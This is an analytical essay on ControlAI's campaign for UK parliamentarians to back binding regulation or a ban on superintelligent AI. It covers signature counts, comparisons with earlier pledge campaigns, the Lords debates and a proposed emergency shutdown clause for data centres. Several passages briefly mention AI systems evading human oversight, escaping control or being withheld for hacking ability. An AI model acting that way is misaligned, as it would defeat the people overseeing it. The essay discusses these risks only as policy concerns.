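García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians in the early meetings were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using ChatGPT for small tasks such as drafting a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Parliamentarians liked being able to ask "silly questions", and several said that their other visitors on the subject were technology firms describing the benefits. Many were surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist shutdown.

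Their objections were mostly practical. One staffer thought ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes, and that even those weren't very good. A parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks, saying "That is what boards are for!" Others suspected chief executives of exaggerating the danger to attract investors. ControlAI's staff answered that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some former employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. This suggests the warnings were sincere, but doesn't show that they were correct.

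Party affiliation made less difference than García Martínez had expected. A member's background mattered more, such as training in computer science, earlier work on environmental problems or having a child who works in technology. After one parliamentarian interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", the staff began bringing up practical next steps much earlier.

García Martínez also warns that politicians are too polite to call an idea stupid, so campaigners should ignore compliments and count actions, such as a signature, an introduction to a colleague, or an offer to sponsor an event. The advice is sensible, but it makes the signature the main measure of success, and a signature is one of the easier things for a polite person to give.

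García Martínez also draws a lesson from the statement's wording. Staffers and MPs who saw the draft warned that nobody would sign anything containing "extinction", but ControlAI kept the word and more than 100 parliamentarians signed. All of these lessons come from the campaigner, and the members who declined might explain their decisions differently.

### How many signed

The most complete figures come from the evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum. It discloses that its co-writer lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. About three of ControlAI's 9 to 15 employees worked on outreach to UK parliamentarians, and they held more than 160 meetings.

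Other counts show how the campaign grew to 125 supporters. Hersey (2025) reported in *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* that it passed 100 in December 2025, and ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, gave a total for January in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026).

| Date | Supporters | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Over 20 | ControlAI |
| 9 December 2025 | Over 100 | Hersey |
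| January 2026 | Over 110 | Andrea Miotti |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 (93 at Westminster, 32 in devolved legislatures) | lgonza |
| August 2026 | Over 125 | ControlAI |

García Martínez says growth was slow up to about ten supporters, steady up to 40 or 50, and then accelerated as members recruited one another. This fits the figures for 2025. If one in three of the 70 or so parliamentarians briefed by mid-May had signed, the campaign had about 25 signatories then, and it passed 100 less than seven months later, adding around eleven a month. Growth then slowed, contrary to this account. The campaign added at most 25 signatories from December to May, or five a month, and the published total had barely moved by August. Staff were by then making the case for a prohibition to people who had already signed, which may have left less effort for recruiting. They may also have run out of members who were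 easy to persuade.

ControlAI reports that 48.5% of the politicians it met later signed, up from about a third in the first half-year. The rate excludes politicians who already supported the campaign before the meeting and those who signed by e-mail without one. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so forty or more of the 125 supporters must have signed some other way, many of them perhaps at a colleague's suggestion. This helps a campaign that hopes to spread by itself, but it also means that a sizeable minority signed without having been persuaded by a briefing.

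Nor does the rate show how Parliament as a whole would respond. According to Miotti, the group wrote to all UK lawmakers, and those who ignored the e-mails do not count against it. The two Houses and the three devolved legislatures have roughly 1,700 members between them, so 125 supporters is about 7%. (lgonza gives 8.9%, apparently by counting devolved supporters but not all of their colleagues.)

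Members of the public contributed less than ControlAI's website implies. The home page partly credits lawmakers' support to "thousands of messages from people like you". UK subscribers to the group's mailing list had sent more than 10,000 e-mails by May 2026, but lgonza estimates that these led directly to only five to ten signatures. The messages may also have helped indirectly, by making MPs more willing to accept a meeting.

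The campaign also had little contact with the people who set government policy. It briefed the prime minister's office, but lgonza found only about one documented ministerial meeting for ControlAI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with at least 530 for the AI industry and its supporters.

### What a signer agreed to

The word "extinction" appears only in the statement's opening sentence, where signers note what scientists and company heads "have stated". The sentence reports what they said in 2023, so a person who thinks the scientists are wrong could sign it honestly. As in its briefings, ControlAI relied on the authority of famous people so that neither the campaigner nor the MP has to defend the claim alone. This probably explains why the warnings about the word turned out to be mistaken.

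The signers praise specialised AI for its contribution to growth, science and public services, then declare that superintelligent systems "would" compromise security, a stronger claim than saying they "could". They make no exception for a well-regulated system. Taken literally, this claim is a good reason to want a ban.

But the signatories then ask the UK to deliver "on its promise" of binding regulation. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to keep their own party's promise. lgonza nevertheless rates the statement as a high-commitment request because its subject is controversial and technical. That rating seems generous for Labour members, though less so for Conservatives, whose party made no such promise.

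A signer is therefore committed to the view that superintelligence is a security threat, and to supporting some enforceable law on the most powerful AI. A signer could still vote against a ban without contradicting the statement, by arguing that safety testing would deal with the threat or that a British ban would achieve nothing if American companies continued their work. Voting against all binding rules would be much harder to reconcile with the statement.

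ControlAI's descriptions of what people signed vary. In May 2025 García Martínez wrote that supporters had "acknowledged the concern" that AI poses an extinction risk, which is accurate. *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes them as "recognizing extinction risks from AI", which goes further than the text. In the impact report, Miotti describes a coalition "recognizing superintelligence as a national security threat", which is also accurate but leaves out the request for regulation. García Martínez openly says that the statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition, and that the argument for prohibition came later, once members understood the problem better.

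ControlAI's *Sign our open statement*, which members of the public can sign, calls for immediate binding rules "to prevent the development of dangerous AI models". It doesn't define "dangerous", but its call to prevent development is much closer to a ban than anything the parliamentarians signed.

Most of the press reported the campaign's demand accurately when it passed 100 supporters in December 2025. Hersey reported that the supporters wanted the government to keep its commitment to legislate on frontier AI. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* presented the campaign as a call for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, to resist American pressure against regulation. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* was subtly wrong to report that the group feared "unregulated" superintelligence. That wording implies that regulation would remove the danger,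 but the signers had declared superintelligence a threat without qualification.

Some supporters did want a ban. One argued that month in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that the promised AI bill should make "the pursuit of superintelligence illegal", with the AI Security Institute as a possible regulator. The writer cited the hundred-strong coalition to show that they were not alone, though the coalition, which had agreed that the matter was serious, had not endorsed that proposal.

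ControlAI's polling also supports the milder demand. García Martínez reports that in a survey of UK opinion the group worked on with the polling firm YouGov, 79% supported creating a UK regulator for AI and 87% supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. Neither figure measures support for a prohibition. The post summarizes the proposals without giving the exact questions or the alternatives offered, so it is hard to tell how much the wording raised support. Few people would oppose requiring proof of safety if the question did not mention the cost. García Martínez uses the poll in meetings to show that voters care, and finds that some politicians are more sensitive to such numbers than others.

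### The supporters

ControlAI's website names 120 supporters: 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the devolved legislatures. (The list has 121 entries because Kim Johnson appears twice.) The website doesn't give their parties. The breakdown below groups the MPs by the party for which they won their seats in 2024.

| Party | Supporters | MPs elected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 |
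| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 |
| Alliance | 1 | 1 |
| SDLP | 1 | 2 |

The campaign is cross-party, as ControlAI says, but its support in the Commons leans heavily to the left and towards small parties. It includes every Plaid Cymru and Green MP elected at the 2024 general election, almost none of the Conservatives or Liberal Democrats, and no Reform UK MPs. Several of the Labour supporters are habitual rebels. John McDonnell, Rachael Maskell, Brian Leishman and Neil Duncan-Jordan have all lost the whip since 2024. Such MPs can start an argument inside a governing party, but their support is little evidence of whether the leadership will follow.

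The Lords list is quite different, with more than a dozen Conservatives among its 44 peers. Many of these are former ministers, including Baroness Evans, who led the House of Lords, and Earl Howe, a former defence minister. Viscount Camrose and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones have both spoken for their parties on technology, so they are better placed than most to influence a party's position. Two bishops and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, also signed. Peers don't have to worry about reselection or marginal seats, which may be why Conservatives have found it easier to sign there than in the Commons.

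Many of the supporters have held government office, but few held it when they signed. Anneliese Dodds, for example, resigned as development minister in February 2025. Naomi Long, Northern Ireland's justice minister since 2024, is only a partial exception because her post carries no responsibility for AI policy. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after lgonza's count of 125, so some of the 25 supporters in those two parliaments are probably no longer members.

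Supporters gave several reasons, not all of them about extinction. Lord Browne, the former defence secretary, used the word "existential" and argued in an endorsement for ControlAI that "control must come first". Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister, complained to City AM that governments were far behind the companies even while senior people in AI were "blowing the whistle". Baroness Berger first told Ahmed that Britain was "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models" and needed to keep at least a small stake in the technology. She also said that companies were racing towards something they admitted could threaten humanity. A government could address her first concern by funding a British AI developer, but that developer might then object to strict limits on what it could build.

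## Earlier pledge campaigns and what became of their signatures

Campaigners have collected British politicians' signatures for decades, on subjects from climate change to student fees, and many of those campaigns are now old enough for their results to be assessed. In 2026, lgonza and a co-writer compared ControlAI with eight of them, mainly on how quickly each had signed up politicians. They did not determine what the politicians did after signing.

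### How fast ControlAI recruited

The study picked well-known and fairly successful campaigns that differed in method, size and political setting. Six of them sought parliamentarians:

- Zero Hour asks MPs and peers to back a Climate and Nature Bill.
- The People's Pledge campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union.
- The Big Ask was a campaign by the environmental group Friends of the Earth for a climate law.
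- The Conservative Environment Network is a caucus of Conservative politicians.
- The Net Zero Scrutiny Group consisted of Conservative MPs who wrote open letters against climate policies.
- Results UK is a charity that runs parliamentary groups on international development.

In the other two campaigns, Greenpeace sought pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign sought them from local councillors, so their totals provide little evidence about Parliament.

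For each campaign, the study recorded the number of supporters, the time taken, the staff, and how demanding and how new the request was. It also listed advantages a campaign might start with, such as founders inside Parliament, celebrity supporters or a sympathetic public, and counted ControlAI as the only campaign with none. lgonza concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most staff-efficient campaigns in the set, and that donors worried about extinction should give it more money. The calculations are worth checking because the writers have ties to ControlAI.

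The table below reworks the study's figures. A staff-year is one person working full-time on Parliament for a year, and the ranges reflect the study's uncertainty about staffing.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Per month | Per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Ask | 412 MPs | 18 months | 22.9 | 14–27 |
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 5.8 | 23 |
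| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 22–45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 MPs | 3 years | 1.4 | 8–33 |
| Results UK | over 375 | 40 years | 0.8 | 1–2 |
| Conservative Environment Network | over 130 MPs at peak | 15 years | 0.7 | 2–3 |

ControlAI recruited signatories about as fast as the People's Pledge and twice as fast as Zero Hour. But the People's Pledge figure covers only MPs, who are harder to recruit than peers. ControlAI gained just under three MPs a month, almost exactly Zero Hour's rate.

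The Big Ask gathered signatures much faster than lgonza's study implies. The study says the campaign lasted three and a half years, but that includes a long effort to strengthen the law after the government had agreed to one. Carter and Childs report in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur* that all 412 MPs signed in the first 18 months. That is about three times ControlAI's rate, although those MPs were only signing an early day motion, one of the easiest things an MP can do.

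The claim of exceptional efficiency doesn't hold up. ControlAI's 31 supporters per staff-year falls inside Zero Hour's range of 22 to 45. The study says that direct briefings beat Zero Hour's methods on this measure, but that is true only if Zero Hour had at least 1.4 people working on Parliament, and the study's own estimate is one to two. All of Zero Hour's supporters sit at Westminster. On the same basis ControlAI's figure drops to 23, near the bottom of Zero Hour's range. (This is slightly unfair to ControlAI, whose staff spent some of their time on the devolved legislatures.)

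There is still a decent case that ControlAI's results are impressive, since it did roughly as well per employee as Zero Hour on a much stranger subject. The staff figures also leave out unpaid work by Zero Hour's volunteers, who made up most of its team of about 15, and by its 75,000 registered supporters. Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, whereas the study found only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before ControlAI started.

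The study also overstates ControlAI's share of all parliamentarians, giving 8.9% when it was about 7%. A share of 8.9% implies a total of about 1,400 members, roughly the size of the two Houses at Westminster alone. ControlAI had 93 supporters at Westminster, a little over 6% of members, and 32 in the devolved legislatures, about 11% of members. Its share at Westminster was slightly below the 6.8% of councillors who signed the Palestine pledge.

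The paper acknowledges other limits. It can't separate ControlAI's method from the skill of its staff, or tell who would have come to the same view without a briefing. Recruitment speed also leaves out the "durability of support through elections". And because the paper compares successful campaigns, it can't show how often a campaign gathers names quickly and then achieves nothing.

### The Big Ask and the Climate Change Act

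Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask in May 2005 to win a law that would force the government to cut carbon dioxide emissions every year. The group wrote a two-page draft bill, and its supporters sent postcards asking their MPs to sign a motion in favour. About 200 postcards seemed enough to persuade an MP to sign. Childs worked on the campaign, so the history he wrote with Carter is partly an insider's account, though it also draws on interviews with politicians and officials.

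More than 200 MPs signed within seven weeks, and by September 2006 the total was 380, well over half of the Commons. Ministers still hadn't promised a law. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary when the campaign began, had said on television that a law wasn't needed.

Party competition led to the breakthrough. David Cameron, who had become Conservative leader in December 2005 and wanted to soften his party's image, called for a climate bill on 1 September 2006 alongside the director of Friends of the Earth. The Liberal Democrats' environment spokesman backed one the same day. David Miliband, Beckett's successor, reportedly said in private, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea." Within six weeks he announced that the government would legislate. The signatures probably helped by making the step safe for Cameron, since so many of his MPs had already signed,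 but they hadn't been enough alone.

MPs kept pressing the government after it published its draft bill, and in June 2008 more than 80 Labour MPs called for a tougher one. According to UK Parliament's *Climate Change Bill* (2007), 260 MPs signed another motion in the same session urging ministers to accept amendments that would strengthen the bill, although five later withdrew their names. The government raised its 2050 target for cutting emissions from 60% to 80% and agreed to cover aviation and shipping. On 28 October 2008 MPs approved the bill by 463 votes to three.

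The signatories got most of what they wanted, but not the annual emissions cuts the original motion called for. Friends of the Earth's *big ask* explains that cutting 3% a year would have meant an 80% cut by 2050. The final Act required the same total cut but set five-year limits, because ministers refused binding annual targets. Bryony Worthington, who had helped think up the campaign and then joined the government team drafting the law, came to regard annual targets as a distraction.

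Friends of the Earth had run similar campaigns for laws on home energy, road traffic and cold homes, and Carter and Childs judge those campaigns much less successful. One lesson the campaigners drew was to ask for a government bill instead of a private member's bill.

The political consensus eventually broke, and the Conservatives now propose to scrap the Act. A group of MPs condemned them for this in a UK parliamentary motion. The Act has outlasted the consensus because a new party leader who drops a commitment in a speech still needs a majority in Parliament to repeal the law.

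### The Climate and Nature Bill meets a government

Zero Hour and members of the Big Ask campaign developed a bill that would commit the UK to climate and nature targets and have a citizens' assembly help write the plan for meeting them. MPs and peers introduced versions of it from September 2020. One of the MPs was Alex Sobel, who later introduced the bill to ban superintelligence. According to Zero Hour's *Yes we CAN! Alex Sobel MP leads a cross party effort*, he brought the climate bill back to the Commons in March 2024.

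Backing this bill was a more definite commitment than signing ControlAI's statement, because the bill had a text that MPs could pass. Zero Hour's *If not now, when?* counts 192 MPs who supported the bill, 89 of them Labour. The party had endorsed the bill's "ambition and objectives" from 2023, while in opposition.

Labour was in government by the time the bill reached its second reading on 24 January 2025. Its sponsor, the Liberal Democrat Roz Savage, told the Commons she trusted that Labour's concern for the environment had "survived their transition into power" (Hansard, *Climate and Nature Bill*, 2025). Zero Hour's *CAN Bill* says the whips refused Labour MPs a free vote and threatened a three-line whip, the strictest instruction to vote with the party. Ministers negotiated with Savage until the last moment, and she agreed not to push the bill to a vote. In return, Ed Miliband, the energy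 secretary, promised to work with the campaign on its aims, "including for legislation".

The government then proposed adjourning the debate until July, when the bill would be too far down the queue for MPs to reach it. MPs agreed by 120 votes to seven. Two more opposed the adjournment but acted as tellers, who count votes and don't cast one. Hansard (2025) lists the names. One of the seven was Christopher Chope, whom Zero Hour calls an "infamous" blocker of private members' bills. Excluding him, at most eight of the bill's 190 or so supporters in the Commons, about 4%, opposed the adjournment.

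Neither Savage nor Sobel was among the eight. The Labour MPs Nadia Whittome and Clive Lewis and the Conservatives Roger Gale and Simon Hoare spoke for the bill but did not vote. No Liberal Democrat voted, according to Beyond the Vote's *Motion to adjourn debate* (2025). Steve Reed, the environment secretary, voted to adjourn. MPs later noted in a motion published by the UK Parliament that he was disappointed the bill had not progressed.

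The 4% figure makes the supporters look worse than they were. MPs were voting on whether to stop the debate, and the bill's sponsor had already accepted a deal. It was also a Friday, when many MPs are in their constituencies. In the debate, Carla Denyer, the Green co-leader, called the ministers' first offer "peanuts" and said the final one, a meeting, a video and a vague promise to cooperate, was even worse. Whittome, who spoke after her, defended the deal, arguing that forcing a vote would throw away concessions campaigners had already won. The voting list doesn't show which MPs agreed with Whittome and which feared the whips or had other plans, but it does show that 190 names were not enough to get the bill a vote.

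The campaign won small concessions. Zero Hour lists four areas in which ministers promised to do more, including nature recovery and the emissions caused by the country's imports. Another 106 MPs signed the motion that mentioned Reed and welcomed Miliband's promise of legislation. Zero Hour's *2025 IN REVIEW* reports that Miliband thanked the campaigners in the first annual climate and nature statement. The bill itself made no further progress, and at the end of April 2026 the UK Parliament still listed only the version that Savage had introduced. By then Zero Hour was promoting a different bill, on nature and national security. Zero Hour's *Can you give me a top line summary of the Nature* (2026) explains that the group now wants to pull "every lever possible" and no longer relies on a single private member's bill.

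### When supporters lose their seats

The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak, about 37% of Conservative MPs. After the 2024 general election it had 49. lgonza treats this as a sign that campaigns that depend on one party are fragile.

The Conservative Environment Network shrank to 49 MPs after the 2024 election because the Conservatives won only 121 seats. Its members made up about 40% of the party's MPs, a slightly larger share than before, but this did not stop the party from turning against the Climate Change Act. Members had endorsed only broad environmental principles, so they could stay in the network without defending any particular law. ControlAI's list could also shrink if Labour loses seats, since more than half of the MPs on it were elected for Labour.

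Supporters concentrated in one party can still get results if the party's leader fears them. The People's Pledge began in March 2011, and that October 81 Conservative MPs defied the whip in an unsuccessful vote for a referendum on EU membership. Cameron, by then prime minister, was also losing voters to the UK Independence Party. He promised a referendum in 2013 and held it in 2016. The study doesn't report how many of the 81 had signed the pledge, and many had wanted a referendum for years, so it is hard to say how much the signatures added. The rebels did show that they would make some sacrifice to act on their views.

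### Signatories who reached office

The Liberal Democrats' pledge on tuition fees is the best-known broken promise of this kind in British politics. Before the 2010 election, the National Union of Students asked candidates to pledge to vote against any increase in university fees. All 57 Liberal Democrats who won seats had signed the pledge, including their leader, Nick Clegg, and many had posed for photographs with it.

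The party then went into coalition with the Conservatives, and the new government proposed to raise the maximum fee in England from about £3,300 a year to £9,000. The coalition agreement let Liberal Democrats abstain. On 9 December 2010 only 21 of the 57 kept their promise by voting against the increase, while 28 supported it and eight did not vote. The government won by 323 votes to 302, so it would have lost if those 28 had abstained. Holding office clearly affected how the party's MPs voted. Its ministers supported the increase, and two MPs resigned as ministerial aides so they could oppose it.

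Each candidate had clearly promised to vote a particular way on a particular question, and anyone could see who had broken the promise. Clegg apologised in 2012, and his party fell to eight seats in 2015, partly because of fees. But that loss came more than four years after the vote on fees, whereas a minister who rebelled would have lost office at once.

A closer parallel to a ban on superintelligence is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which countries adopted at the UN in 2017. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons asks legislators to pledge to work for their own country to join. Katrín Jakobsdóttir signed the pledge, but Iceland, a NATO member, did not join while she was prime minister from 2017 to 2024. Anthony Albanese, another supporter, persuaded the Australian Labor Party in 2018 to commit to joining once in government. After he became prime minister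 in 2022, Australia stopped voting against the treaty at the UN and began to abstain, but more than three years later it had still not signed. Both countries rely for their defence on the United States, which opposes the treaty. A government that wanted to ban superintelligence might face similar pressure from an ally that is home to most of the leading AI companies.

Andy Burnham, the prime minister whom MPs and peers asked to back Sobel's superintelligence bill, has a mixed record on climate pledges. As mayor of Greater Manchester he supported the Climate and Nature Bill, and in June 2025 he backed a proposed treaty to phase out fossil fuels. Dunne and Dwyer (2026) report in *28 quotes from new UK leader Andy Burnham on climate, net-zero* that a year later, while seeking the Labour leadership, he said he had "something of an open mind" about new drilling in the North Sea. He still voted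 for the country's next legal limit on emissions days after he returned to the Commons, according to Zero Hour's *What's next PM means for climate and nature*. Zero Hour has since started a petition asking him to rule out new drilling and pass its latest bill.

### When pledges hold

Political scientists have found that parties keep more of their promises than most voters think. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), by Robert Thomson and colleagues, examined more than 20,000 pledges from 12 countries. Parties that governed alone had the best record. In a coalition, a pledge was more likely to be fulfilled if the party that made it held the premiership or if its partner had promised something similar, and neither was true of the Liberal Democrats' pledge on tuition fees.

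These findings concern party manifestos, which leaders approve and expect to answer for. An individual MP's signature is weaker because the party usually decides how the MP votes. MPs in the same party have very similar voting records on whipped issues, according to mySociety's *New to TheyWorkForYou*. The group, which runs a website that tracks MPs, now lists the motions and letters they sign because these reveal differences that whipped votes hide. Signatures therefore help show what an MP would like to happen, but they are much less useful for predicting votes.

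Pledges can bind individual politicians when voters are watching. In survey experiments, the American political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling found that people judge a politician more harshly for breaking a formal pledge than for changing an ordinary position. The standard example is the promise not to raise income taxes that the group Americans for Tax Reform collects from candidates for Congress. Most Republicans sign it and few break it, since a rival could use a broken pledge against them in the next primary election. But in the tuition fee vote, most of the signatories broke their pledge once their leaders had made a deal, even though voters cared strongly about the issue.

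The Big Ask had very favourable conditions. Rival leaders wanted credit for the same policy, and the government wrote and carried the bill itself. Friends of the Earth also avoided specifying how emissions should fall, and even declined to rule out nuclear power, so that ministers could accept the law without accepting the group's whole programme. Zero Hour attracted similar supporters but had to rely on a private member's bill, and the government preferred its existing laws.

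On this evidence, ControlAI's milder demand for binding regulation of the most powerful AI has better prospects than a ban on superintelligence. Labour's manifesto promised such regulation but not a ban, and Thomson and colleagues found that parties governing alone, as Labour now does, are the most likely to keep their manifesto promises. Constituents have also applied little pressure so far. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent about 10,000 e-mails by May 2026, or about 15 per constituency, while Friends of the Earth needed around 200 postcards to win over a single MP.

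## The parliamentary debates and the emergency shutdown amendment

Members of the House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, and both times the peer who opened the debate thanked ControlAI for its help. Both were "questions for short debate", in which members speak for a few minutes each, a minister replies and nobody votes. A peer can ask for a ban in this format at almost no risk but, without a vote, doesn't find out how many colleagues would support one.

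### Lord Fairfax's debate on 8 January

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative who had signed ControlAI's statement, opened the debate on 8 January in Grand Committee, which sits away from the main chamber. He quoted Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, who had recently warned of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". In the copy of the official record on Parallel Parliament (2026), Fairfax asks the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in the UK, and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it. These demands went much further than the statement, which had committed him only to binding regulation.

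At least four of the 12 speakers before the minister had signed the statement: Fairfax, Lord Goldsmith, Lord Clement-Jones and Viscount Camrose. Goldsmith supported a prohibition and said many in the room had already called for one, which was an exaggeration if he meant ControlAI's signatories. Clement-Jones wanted binding legislation. Camrose, speaking for the Conservative front bench, asked for an internationally agreed definition of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) and for Britain to lead work on global standards. He did not repeat the request for binding British rules that he had signed.

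Advanced AI depends on chips that only a small number of lithography machines can make. Companies install those chips in very large data centres, some of them in Britain, so a government could keep track of the chips. Goldsmith also asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. Ten weeks later, an MP proposed a law on such mechanisms.

Baroness Kidron, who belongs to no party, thought Britain would lose control long before any superintelligence arrived, by relying on American companies whose systems the state can't inspect or stop using. The Green peer Baroness Bennett doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence and was more concerned about power cuts. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, proposed a commission like the one that Mary Warnock led on human embryology from 1982 to 1984. Warnock's committee set a 14-day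 limit for research on an embryo when scientists could keep one alive for only a couple of days. The rule has lasted 40 years, which suggests that limits set before a technology exists can hold, although no company stood to make large profits by breaking this one.

Lord Leong, replying for the government, described the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI), which had tested more than 30 frontier models and would distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. He wanted regulators to deal with most AI at the point of use, such as when an employer or a lender relies on it to make a decision. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this let the developers of general-purpose AI escape regulation. Leong answered that the government was still working out at which level to regulate. He later told Kidron that he personally thought it would be very difficult to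 write one bill covering everything. He did not take up any of Fairfax's requests.

### Lord Hunt's debate on 29 January

Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, raised the subject in the main chamber, asking what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Ten people spoke besides those speaking for the government (Parallel Parliament, 2026), and at least one of them, Clement-Jones, had signed ControlAI's statement. Hunt and Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, both thanked the group for its support.

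The speakers were almost evenly divided. Hunt, Foster, Clement-Jones, Lord Strasburger and the Bishop of Hereford favoured a moratorium. Lord Tarassenko, Lord Patel and Lord Markham opposed one, and Lord Stevenson hoped the minister would confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. She wanted Britain to act alone in the meantime by making companies report what they were doing with AI and submit to audits.

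Hunt's main evidence was that rival countries had made treaties even in bad times, including a nuclear agreement in the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s. Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, replied that nuclear weapons had spread anyway, even though building them takes enormous and visible facilities. He thought superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium might let North Korea or al-Qaeda build it first. Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, but the difficulty of detecting violations affects both kinds.

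The strength of Markham's objection depends on how much computing power a superintelligence would need. If it needs data centres as large as those used for today's frontier models, inspectors can look for the chips Goldsmith described, and al-Qaeda could not plausibly build it. If training comes to need much less computing power, the objection becomes much stronger.

Tarassenko opposed a moratorium. He had talked to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, and concluded that it would be unenforceable. But he asked the government to consult on regulating general-purpose AI, and to consider a law requiring companies to open their models to AISI for safety tests, which they currently do voluntarily. These requests were very close to what ControlAI's signatories had asked for.

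Clement-Jones blurred the same distinction in the other direction. He told the House that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, then listed the group's proposals, including a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence. Listeners would probably have concluded that all of those parliamentarians wanted a ban.

Baroness Lloyd, the minister, said she couldn't speculate about further legislation and argued that Britain would be safest as a global leader in developing and deploying AI. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, reported this as the government's dismissal of Hunt's call. Hunt's view was nearly the opposite, since he regarded the race to develop superintelligence as the source of the danger.

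Foster said that two debates within a month showed that concern was growing. ControlAI had helped with both, so they also show that a small campaign can get its subject debated in the Lords. Baroness Berger, another signatory, raised the subject again on 3 February by asking when superintelligence would arrive. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), Leong replied that some experts think AI could overtake people by 2030, with a large impact on the British economy and national security. This is fairly close to the signatories' claim about security, but Leong didn't say whether the impact would be good or bad.

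### The shutdown amendment

On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled new clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that updates the cyber security duties on essential services and extends them to data centres. ControlAI helped draft the clause, according to lgonza.

NC12 would have let ministers make regulations under which the Secretary of State could order a data centre, or an AI system running in one, to shut down in an emergency. It would not have obliged them to make any. Under the text in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), an emergency would exist if the Secretary of State had reasonable grounds to believe that:

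- there was a compromise to the security or operation of important computer networks;
- an AI system that a data centre used or deployed had caused or contributed to it, whether or not the system acted autonomously; and
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

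This would cover both terrorists who attack the power grid with an ordinary AI model and a superintelligence that escapes human control. It would do much less about a superintelligence still under development. A system counts as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to organisations that provide essential services, and ministers could not act until something had gone wrong with a network. A company could probably build a superintelligence in private without meeting the definition. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argued in comments reproduced in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* that the power would help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil, but that seems doubtful as the amendment is drafted.

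Data centres that train or run AI would have had to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the government and practise for emergencies. Failing to comply would have been a criminal offence. The Secretary of State would have had seven days to explain any shutdown to Parliament, and operators could have asked the High Court to cancel an order or award compensation.

Sobel expected preparation to cost little, because the duties would fall on only a handful of data centres. Using the power could cost far more, because data centres support almost all economic activity, as Sobel told MPs, and switching one off might interrupt the services that ministers were trying to protect. Shutting down only the AI system would reduce that problem.

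NC12 also required a report to Parliament every six months on the possible causes of such emergencies. The reports had to cover hostile uses of AI, autonomous cyber-attacks, and the development of AI that could endanger national security by itself, escape human control and destabilise international relations. The clause includes superintelligent AI in this last category but doesn't really define it, and no legal duty depends on whether a particular system qualifies. ControlAI nevertheless calls the wording a definition of superintelligence in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* and suggests it could be the first in law. The reporting duty could still have been useful to the campaign, because ministers would have had to discuss superintelligence in public twice a year even if they never made the shutdown regulations.

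Eleven MPs co-sponsored NC12. Seven were Labour: Chris Bloore, Dawn Butler, Neil Duncan-Jordan, Brian Leishman, John McDonnell, Samantha Niblett and John Whitby. Two were Conservatives, Sir Desmond Swayne and the former science minister George Freeman. The others were Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent Iqbal Mohamed.

The Speaker selected the clause for debate on 16 June in a large group of amendments, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Sobel cited a 2024 ransomware attack on the NHS supplier Synnovis, which disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments, and Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities (Hansard, 2026). He then told MPs he would not push the clause to a vote, and invited the minister to consider adding it to the bill.

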